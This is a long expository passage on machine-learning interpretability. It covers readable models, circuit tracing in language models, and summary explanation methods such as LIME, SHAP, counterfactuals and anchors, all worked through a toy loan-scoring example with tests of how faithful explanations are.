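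The Rashomon set is a problem for readable models too, because two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular applicant. If the bank picks the more readable model and it refuses a loan, the applicant can check exactly how it reached that decision, but she will not learn that the other model would have approved her.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and analysts' time, and that companies that charge per prediction would lose business if the whole model fitted on a card. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same problem. This would at least replace a general belief about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with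 a measurement for each case.

### When readable models stop being readable

Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A decision tree with 20 questions along every path has 1,048,576 endpoints. At 50 endpoints to a page, it would fill about 21,000 pages, and no regulator could read it through to look for unfair rules.

Some decision trees are larger than they need to be. Older methods build a tree one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole tree. According to Rudin, they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. A better search method can remove the unnecessary conditions, but it cannot shorten a tree whose accuracy depends on all its branches.

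Inputs that mean little to people, like the data broker's "factor 7", can also make a model unreadable. If a model gave every pixel of a photograph a weight, nobody could say what pixel 4,012 contributes to recognising a sparrow. Rudin and her colleagues instead built networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the network matches the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. The network actually uses these similarities to classify the bird, and its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary networks it was based on.

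However, the network also learned its measure of similarity in training. A viewer can see that it matched one throat to another without knowing whether it responded to the colour, the markings or the lighting. The viewer can follow the final sum, but not how the network computed the numbers that go into it.

### A test for inherent explainability

Rudin thinks interpretability varies too much between fields to have a single definition. Merry and colleagues nevertheless proposed a general test in December 2025. The test builds on their view that an explanation consists of a hypothesis about what a part of a model does and evidence for that hypothesis.

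The test starts with a drawing of the model as a network of inputs, calculations and outputs, with arrows showing where each number goes. The model passes if someone can explain every part, which the paper calls structural coverage, and how the parts combine at every stage up to the complete model, which it calls compositional coverage. Each explanation needs evidence that its audience accepts, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes a part and records what changes.

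For the loan model, structural coverage requires four statements, one each for income, debt, missed payments and the further deduction. Someone with only these would not know whether the bank adds the penalties together or multiplies them. Compositional coverage also requires a statement that the bank adds the four amounts and approves the loan if the total is 0 or more.

A linear formula with 10,000 inputs shows why both kinds of coverage matter. Each weight is easy to describe, but the only available description of the whole formula may be that it adds up 10,000 weighted inputs, which explains almost nothing. The formula could pass if its inputs fell into meaningful groups, such as a patient's medicines and laboratory results, but automatically generated inputs might not form such groups.

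The full decision logic of an ordinary neural network is hard to read because it is hard to say what the network's parts are. Merry and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It has 336 connections, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose a subset of them. Nothing in the wiring indicates which subsets do a recognisable job, so researchers need some other guide to where the parts are. The number of subsets alone does not make the search hopeless, since there are also far more possible rule lists than CORELS could ever try.

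The paper applies the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model has 12 inputs and three interaction terms. Its full explanation has 17 statements: one for each input, four on how groups of inputs combine, and one for the whole model. The statement about age, for example, is that each additional year raises the risk by roughly 7 to 8%. Another input is a deprivation index, which is itself a composite score, so a doctor who wanted to know why a patient had a high value would have to look outside the model.

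Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for inherent explainability, so a model that fails might still be explainable in some other way. The test also relies on people to judge whether an audience understands the statements and accepts the evidence. Merry and colleagues wrote their account of PREDICT for academics familiar with predictive models. Patients would need another version, and someone would have to check that they understood it.

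### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained neural network's internal parts to try to work out what the network computes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's origins to researchers who examined neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. Most neurons in a language model, however, respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

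Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or the word "digital". A circuit is a group of connected features that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI company Anthropic's method for finding both.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, attention components move information between tokens, and neurons then process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the neurons' output. This network has far more units than the original has neurons, and the training penalises it for using many at once, which pushes each unit towards one narrow function. Researchers label these units, called features,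 by reading passages in which they are active.

Substituting the features for the original neurons gives a replacement model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. It reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement picked the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. The researchers had excluded cases that the original got wrong or was very confident about.

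To study one prompt more exactly, the researchers correct the replacement model. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features did not reproduce. The corrected model gives the same output as the original for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The matching output also does not show that both models reach it in the same way.

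The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt led to the output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is

activity of the first feature × weight of the connection between them

If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 0.5, the arrow would have a strength of 1.5. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, which determines how active it is.

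Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. This makes the graph easier to take in but leaves out more of the computation. They measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced the score to 0.58.

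### Testing a graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer is Austin. The model might have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

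The graph showed two paths to the answer "Austin". One ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote that answer. The other was more direct. The researchers labelled and grouped the features, then tested whether the original model behaved as the graph predicted.

When the researchers suppressed the group of Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran a similar sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. When they ran the original sentence with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain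 the switch.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successes. Even for those, they say they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They give no exact figure for how much of the Dallas computation remains unexplained. The 21.7% error measures only how well the replacement model imitates the neurons, and excludes the attention patterns, the nodes removed from the graph and the detail lost when researchers group features under one label.

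The missing attention patterns can hide the main step in how the model reaches an answer. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model correctly chose B. The graph traced this choice to features that respond to text after "(b)", but did not show how the model connected the right year with that option. In another case, the model refused an oddly spelled request to write malware. Almost every node on the misspelled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words.

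*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to show which features cause the model to attend to a particular token. Gao and colleagues consider this progress but note that the results are seldom simple, because several attention components often jointly perform one function.

Labels are another source of error. While studying how the model adds two numbers, Ameisen and colleagues labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every pair of numbers below 100. A feature connected with refusing harmful requests has no such complete list of cases to test.

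### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a network to be easier to read from the start, rather than untangling an ordinary one afterward. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python programming tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with comparable performance.

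One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began, then copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. The circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself, and removing the circuits' nodes from the full models severely damaged their performance.

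Another circuit chooses the right number of closing brackets for a list inside a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Because a long list would dilute the average, the researchers predicted that the full model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had not used long lists to find the circuit, so their correct prediction is strong evidence that their account of it was right.

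The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They have not been able to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect such networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and checked the rule on new text. The rules passed for about 15% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most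 non-zero weights still have no short rule that passes the test. Even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters and leaves out what it contributes to the calculation.

Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active at once, without restricting the weights. Their model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and at most eight neurons per layer are active at any token. They trained it on short children's stories. Given a sentence in which a hungry boy looks for something to do, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left switched on, it still gave "eat" 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 more examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same level, with a median of 12. These sets of neurons do not explain how attention moved information between words.

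Because its neurons are readable, this model can also be used to test methods for interpreting ordinary networks. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder, a simpler relative of the network behind Anthropic's replacement models, to recover the neurons' known effects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its average similarity to them was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, an older method. The features researchers find this way are therefore related to a network's real parts but not exact copies of them.

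The same authors are more hopeful than Gao and colleagues about the resources needed. Their measurements suggest that a model can cut its active neurons from 64 to eight and keep the same prediction error with only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. That estimate comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories, and large language models may not follow the same pattern.

### When a complete account is also an understandable one

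Readers can understand a complete account if it has few parts, each part means something to them, and they can follow how the parts combine. The loan formula meets these conditions for every possible applicant, while the quotation-mark circuit meets them for one task. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections its four main components have to the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter when the same components do something else, so a complete explanation of one behaviour does not fully explain the components that produce it.

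People may not be able to follow how the parts of a large network combine. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as giving a detailed account of a model's logic that may itself be complex. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable language models perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would make the accounts more complete but no easier to understand. Researchers could still use such accounts to look for particular faults, and Barez and colleagues treat such practical work as a separate aim from complete understanding.

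Readers also differ in what they can follow. A circuit diagram that satisfies a specialist would be no use to a loan applicant, even if it covered the entire model. For a decision based on income, debt and missed payments, the bank can use a formula that the applicant can check herself. If a language model reads her income from a payslip, the formula will still show exactly how the bank used that figure, but not how the language model arrived at it.

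## How summary explanations are made

An applicant who cannot understand a system's full logic, or whose bank keeps it secret, has to rely on a summary. Several methods can compute one automatically, and they may produce different explanations for the same refusal. A bank that published its whole formula would still have a reason to offer a summary, because people seldom want a complete account of why something happened.

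### Why people want few causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

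Miller also finds that people select among causes when they explain an event. Psychologists have used a short story about a fatal car accident whose causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people who explain the accident mention only a few. They tend to choose unusual causes. For example, faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch.

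The refused loan applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, might compare herself with a neighbour who got a loan. If the neighbour has the same income and debt but no missed payments, the missed payment alone explains why the bank treated them differently. If the neighbour has the same debt and one missed payment but an income of 60, the difference in income explains it. She could get either explanation from the bank's formula, but she would have to work out which one applied.

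Miller argues that contrastive answers are easier to produce as well as to understand, because the explainer only needs to find what differs between the two cases. But people often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind, so someone has to guess it. Treating "Why was I refused?" as "Why was I refused rather than not refused?" does not help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. His findings therefore support short explanations that answer the question a person has in mind, but one based on the wrong foil may be no use to her.

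### LIME's local fit

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates a model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs, whatever its internal workings. The software makes altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple formula to the results by choosing the simple model g that minimises

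L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, L is the weighted error that g makes on the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weight of a copy z is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D measures its distance from the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For text, each copy is the document with some words removed, and the output is a short list of words with a weight for each. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the data, which its accuracy score had not revealed.

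A simplified version for the loan varies only the applicant's debt. With her income and missed payment unchanged, debts of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 thousand euros produce scores of 8, 6, −2, −4 and −6. If her own case has a weight of 1, the nearest two copies 0.5 each and the outer two 0.25 each, the best straight line falls by 2 points for every extra thousand euros of debt. If the copies' debts range only from 11 to 13 thousand, the line falls by 1 point instead. The first line is steeper because the further deduction of 6 points starts once debt passes 10 thousand, and a straight line can only represent that jump as a slope, so the applicant can't learn from either result that the jump exists.

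Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly curved or uneven model may have no faithful straight-line explanation, even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggest estimating how well the line fits and showing the user the result. The features chosen for the explanation also limit what LIME can find. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", an explanation that can only highlight parts of the picture will not identify the tint as the reason.

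### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP also gives each input a number, but it requires the numbers to add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a reference value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The share of input i is

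φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have those of a reference case. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the inputs could switch.

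The reference applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and no missed payments, and scores 12. The refused applicant scores −2, so the difference to divide among the inputs is −14. Both applicants have the same income, so income contributes 0 regardless of the order in which the inputs are switched. The contributions of debt and missed payments depend on which of the two is switched first.

| Order | Debt's contribution | Missed payment's contribution |
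|---|---|---|
| Debt switches first | −4 (from 12 to 8) | −10 (from 8 to −2) |
| Missed payment switches first | −10 (from 8 to −2) | −4 (from 12 to 8) |
| Average | −7 | −7 |

Debt and the missed payment each lower the score by 4 when switched first. A further 6 is deducted only when both have switched, so all of it is attributed to whichever switches second, and averaging over the two orders gives each half. The final attributions are −7 for debt, −7 for the missed payment and 0 for income, which add up to −14. They would be the same if the bank had deducted 7 for each separately, so the applicant can't tell from them that part of the deduction came from the combination.

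Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the attributions add up to the output, absent inputs get 0, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The calculation takes a lot of computing because every extra input doubles the number of possible groups of inputs. Three inputs form eight groups, while 30 form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

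### How the reference changes an attribution

The Shapley formula does not determine which reference to use. If the bank compared the applicant with someone who has the same debt and missed payment but an income of 60, income would get −10 and the other inputs 0. If the reference had the same income and debt but no missed payments, the missed payment would get all of the −10 and income would get 0 again. Both reference applicants have a score of 8, so the bank would have approved either.

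SHAP usually compares a case with an average over many others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the results as answering why the model gave this output rather than its average output. In Miller's terms, the average is the foil, whether or not the applicant had it in mind. There may be no real case with that average score.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) measured how the choice of reference group affects attributions, using a model that predicted defaults and was trained on data from Lending Club, a US lending company. They examined a high-income borrower whom the model would reject. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income and the ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, income had 0.02 and the ratio had 0.03.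 The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons. They consider the comparison with accepted applicants more suitable, because someone asking about a rejection is unlikely to want a comparison with other rejected people.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If the bank used two reference applicants with incomes of 30 and 50, the refused applicant's income would get an attribution of +5 against the first and −5 against the second, which average to 0. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of bicycle rentals, where the hour of the day had a very small average attribution but was the most important input in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

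A summary explanation also depends on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends every man and no women, in a population where all the good lifters are men. SHAP's original definition fills in unknown inputs from people who share the known ones, so if someone is known to lift well, the filled-in sex is always male. For a man who lifts well, sex and lifting ability therefore get equal credit, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. A common variant fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones and gives lifting ability no credit.

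### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that she would have received the loan if she had earned £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, without having to follow the model's internal logic.

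Their method searches for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the original case x but produces a chosen output y′. It solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance from the original case. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. As a first choice for the distance, they suggest

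d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the inputs. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values from the median for that input. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the input varies a lot between people.

The loan model is small enough to search by hand for changes that raise the score to 0 or more. Changing any one of three inputs would lead to approval: a debt of 10, a clean payment record, or an income of 44, which gives 22 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 0.

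Which of these is closest depends on the scale. Suppose the typical deviations among the bank's customers are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for missed payments. Dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 4/10 = 0.4, 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the software recommends raising income. At a bank whose customers have more similar incomes, with a deviation of 5, the distance for income would be 0.8 and the software would recommend paying off debt. The distance formula also matters. If the first bank squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest answer would be to raise income by about 2.4 and cut debt by about 0.8.

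Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 2.7, using an unscaled distance produced a counterfactual with an impossible average of 8.4. Using their preferred distance kept the average at 2.7 and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For the black students in their examples, the nearest counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

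A counterfactual also omits what has to stay the same. If the applicant takes a better-paid job and borrows 1 to move house, she will have an income of 44 and a debt of 13, and the bank will refuse her again with a score of −1. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who learns that she needs a bank balance of $14,000 and plans to save for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that an even larger balance would do no harm. Both assumptions hold for only some models, and she can't tell from the counterfactual whether the bank's model is one of them. The paper proposes adding a card that states these limits.

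### Rules and surrogate models

An anchor is an if-then rule that is enough to fix a model's decision in nearly every case the rule covers. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls such rules local "sufficient" conditions. The software starts with one case and looks for conditions that it meets, such as "debt above 10". It then generates other cases that meet the same conditions. The rule's precision is the share of these cases in which the model makes the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method selects the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a required precision. An earlier version, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever improves precision most.

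The software might find that the bank refuses 96% of the generated applicants who have a missed payment and a debt above 10. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) gives the method's default tolerance as 5%, so this rule would pass. The rule is the same as the bank's one-sentence explanation and is wrong for the 4% whose incomes are high enough. Adding "income of 40 or less" would remove every exception, because half the income would be at most 20 and the deductions would exceed 20. But the longer rule covers fewer people, so the software would choose the shorter one.

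The applicant cannot learn from an anchor how to get a loan. The rule does not cover someone with no missed payments, but the bank would still refuse him if he had an income of 40 and a debt of 30. The Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and AI, also points out that the method must divide continuous inputs into ranges. The cut-offs can be arbitrary, and a strict precision requirement may leave no suitable rule.

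A global surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complex one over its whole range of inputs and serves as its explanation. An analyst collects many inputs, records the complex model's outputs and trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce those outputs. The analyst then measures how often the two models agree.

The loan formula without its further deduction would be one such surrogate. It gives the wrong decision only for people with a missed payment, a debt above 10, and a score of at least 0 but below 6 before the further deduction. If 3% of applicants are in that group, the surrogate agrees with the bank 97% of the time, but the refused applicant is among the 3%. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how accurate an approximation is, how easy it is to understand and how many cases it covers. LIME covers fewer cases, whereas a global surrogate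 covers them all but has to lose some accuracy or simplicity.

### Reasons derived from scores

US lenders were producing short lists of reasons long before most of these methods existed, because the law requires them to explain refusals. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two calculations that official guidance from 1985 suggests. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

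For the loan model, the bank first has to decide where to count the further deduction of 6. Suppose the bank counts it under missed payments. The averages in this table are invented.

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 14 | +6 | 26 | −6 |
| Debt | −12 | −9 | −3 | −10 | −2 |
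| Missed payments | −10 | −3 | −7 | −2 | −8 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "missed payments" and "debt", and the second produces "missed payments" and "income". If the bank had counted the 6 under debt, debt would have come first in the first comparison.

These lists are often vaguer than counterfactuals. The guidance allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how large a change would help. Barocas and colleagues still see a use for the lists, because an applicant may deserve to know what counted most heavily against her, even if she can't change it. A counterfactual might instead point her to something easy to change and hide the main obstacle. They add that it is unclear whether lenders use the two suggested calculations.

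### Why true summaries can point to different inputs

The next table sets out what each method would give the refused applicant in the examples above.

| Method | What goes in | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Her case and altered copies | Best simple formula near her case | Each extra 1 of debt costs about 2 points | The jump when debt passes 10 |
| SHAP | Her case and a reference | Average contribution over all orders | Debt −7, missed payment −7, income 0 | Which change would reverse the decision |
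| Counterfactual | Her case, a target and a distance | Nearest case with the desired result | An income of 44 would be enough | The other inputs that count |
| Anchor | Her case and generated cases | Broadest rule with high precision | Refusal for a missed payment and debt above 10 | The exceptions, and how to get approval |
| Global surrogate | Many cases and the model's outputs | Simple model that imitates the outputs | Half of income − debt − 4 per missed payment | The further deduction |
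| Principal reasons | Her points and average points | Largest shortfalls | Missed payments, debt | Amounts and often directions |

SHAP gives the applicant's income an attribution of 0, while the counterfactual shows that a higher income would take her over the threshold. Both are correct. SHAP explains the difference between her score and a reference applicant's, and because the two have the same income, income contributes nothing to that difference. The counterfactual still holds because a higher income would raise her score whatever the reference applicant earns.

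Conversely, *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that an input with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision. A second applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 22 and one missed payment has a score of −12. Against the same reference, his missed payment gets an attribution of −7, the same as the first applicant's. Removing it would get the first applicant a loan, but it would only raise the second applicant's score to −2, and the bank would still refuse him.

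None of the summaries includes the extra penalty. The anchor comes closest because it includes both conditions, but it doesn't show that together they lower the score by 6 points beyond their separate effects. The applicant could have discovered the penalty if the bank had reported scores along with its counterfactuals. Cutting her debt by 2 would raise her score by 8, far more than the 2 points she would expect from the rest of the formula.

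The bank or its software supplier usually makes the choices that produce these differences. It selects the reference applicants, the scale for comparing income with debt, and the number of reasons. Zhong describes this step more generally as an analyst selecting part of the evidence about a system and presenting it to a recipient, who may read it differently. Barocas and colleagues warn that making this selection gives lenders a new kind of power. For example, a lender that offers several interest rates could tell an applicant how to qualify for the most profitable one and not mention what she would need for a cheaper loan.

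Merrick and Taly propose that the person receiving an explanation choose the reference. For counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different ones, so that an applicant who can't earn more might learn that paying off debt would also work. Barocas and colleagues accept that this helps, and that a tool for trying out changes would too. But each additional answer reveals more of the model. An applicant who could enter any figures and see the score would soon notice the jump as debt passes 10, and with a few more trials she could work out the formula the bank wanted to keep secret.

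## How closely a summary matches the system

Few applicants get to try out changes until they know the bank's formula. Most receive one summary and have to trust that it describes the bank's model. When a summary predicts decisions, the simplest measure of its fidelity is

fidelity = cases in which summary and system agree ÷ all cases tested

In this example, a bank's model scores 18 loan applicants, one for each combination of an income of 30, 40 or 50, a debt of 8, 12 or 16, and zero or one missed payment. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 0. An analyst summarises the model with the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment and a debt above 10". The table shows each applicant's score, and bold type marks the applicants for whom the rule is wrong.

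| Missed payments | Debt | Income 30 | Income 40 | Income 50 | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 17 | Approve |
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 13 | Approve |
| 0 | 16 | **−1** | 4 | 9 | Approve |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 13 | Approve |
| 1 | 12 | −7 | −2 | **3** | Refuse |
| 1 | 16 | −11 | −6 | −1 | Refuse |

The rule agrees with the bank on 16 of the 18 applicants, a fidelity of 89%. It wrongly predicts a refusal for the applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. It also wrongly predicts an approval for the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 16 and no missed payments, so the bank could not use it to explain his refusal.

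A correct prediction can still come with a misleading reason. The rule and the bank both refuse the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 16 and one missed payment, so his case counts as an agreement. He would infer from the rule that a clean record would get him the loan, but without the missed payment his score would still be −1.

The loan formula without its further deduction of 6 agrees with the bank on 15 of the 18 applicants, which makes it slightly worse than the rule by this measure. But it is right about both applicants in bold and wrong about three others, including the one with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. An analyst who picks the summary with the higher fidelity is therefore also choosing which applicants are given a false explanation.

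The percentage also depends on which applicants the analyst tests. The rule is right about all six applicants with a debt of 8. If each of them appeared ten times in the test, the rule would agree with the system in 70 of 72 cases, or 97%, but would still be wrong about the same two people. At a bank that approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" would have a fidelity of 95% but would not explain any refusals.

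### Deleting inputs

A feature attribution doesn't predict decisions, so analysts have to test it in other ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these tests. In a common one, the analyst removes the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and records how far the output moves. It should move further than when the analyst removes inputs at random. A measure called infidelity checks the size of each attribution as well as its rank. It is the average, over a set of removals, of

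(change predicted by the attribution − actual change in the output)²

so a perfect match gives 0.

For the applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, SHAP gave −7 to debt and −7 to the missed payment, compared with someone who had a debt of 8 and a clean record. Based on these values, replacing her debt with 8 should raise her score by 7, but it rises by 10, from −2 to 8, because the further deduction disappears too. The squared error is therefore 9. Replacing only the missed payment also gives an error of 9, and replacing both gives 0, since the predicted and actual changes are both 14. The average error across the three tests is 6, but an analyst who tested only the joint replacement would have reported an error of 0.

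An analyst who removes an input has to replace it with something, such as a black or blurred patch in a photograph. The model may never have seen such a patch in training, so its output may fall only because the picture is unfamiliar. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called "remove and retrain". They delete the top-ranked inputs from all the training data, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. If the attribution found the important inputs, the model trained without them should do much worse. Each test requires a full round of training, and the result applies to a retrained model instead of the one that made the decision.

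### Randomising the model and planting a rule

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this principle to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

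Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Viewers could easily mistake these maps for good explanations, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason to call something a bird. With Integrated Gradients, another method, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals.

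*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the pictures used. Guided backpropagation also passed on tasks designed so that only one of several objects in a picture determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing also proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

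Researchers can test whether an attribution highlights the right pixels if they know which ones the model uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes this possible by adding a watermark to X-ray images. The researchers keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a watermark that depends on the resulting label. If r is 0.6, a model that ignores the watermark can be right at most 60% of the time. A model that does better must be using the watermark, so a good attribution should highlight it.

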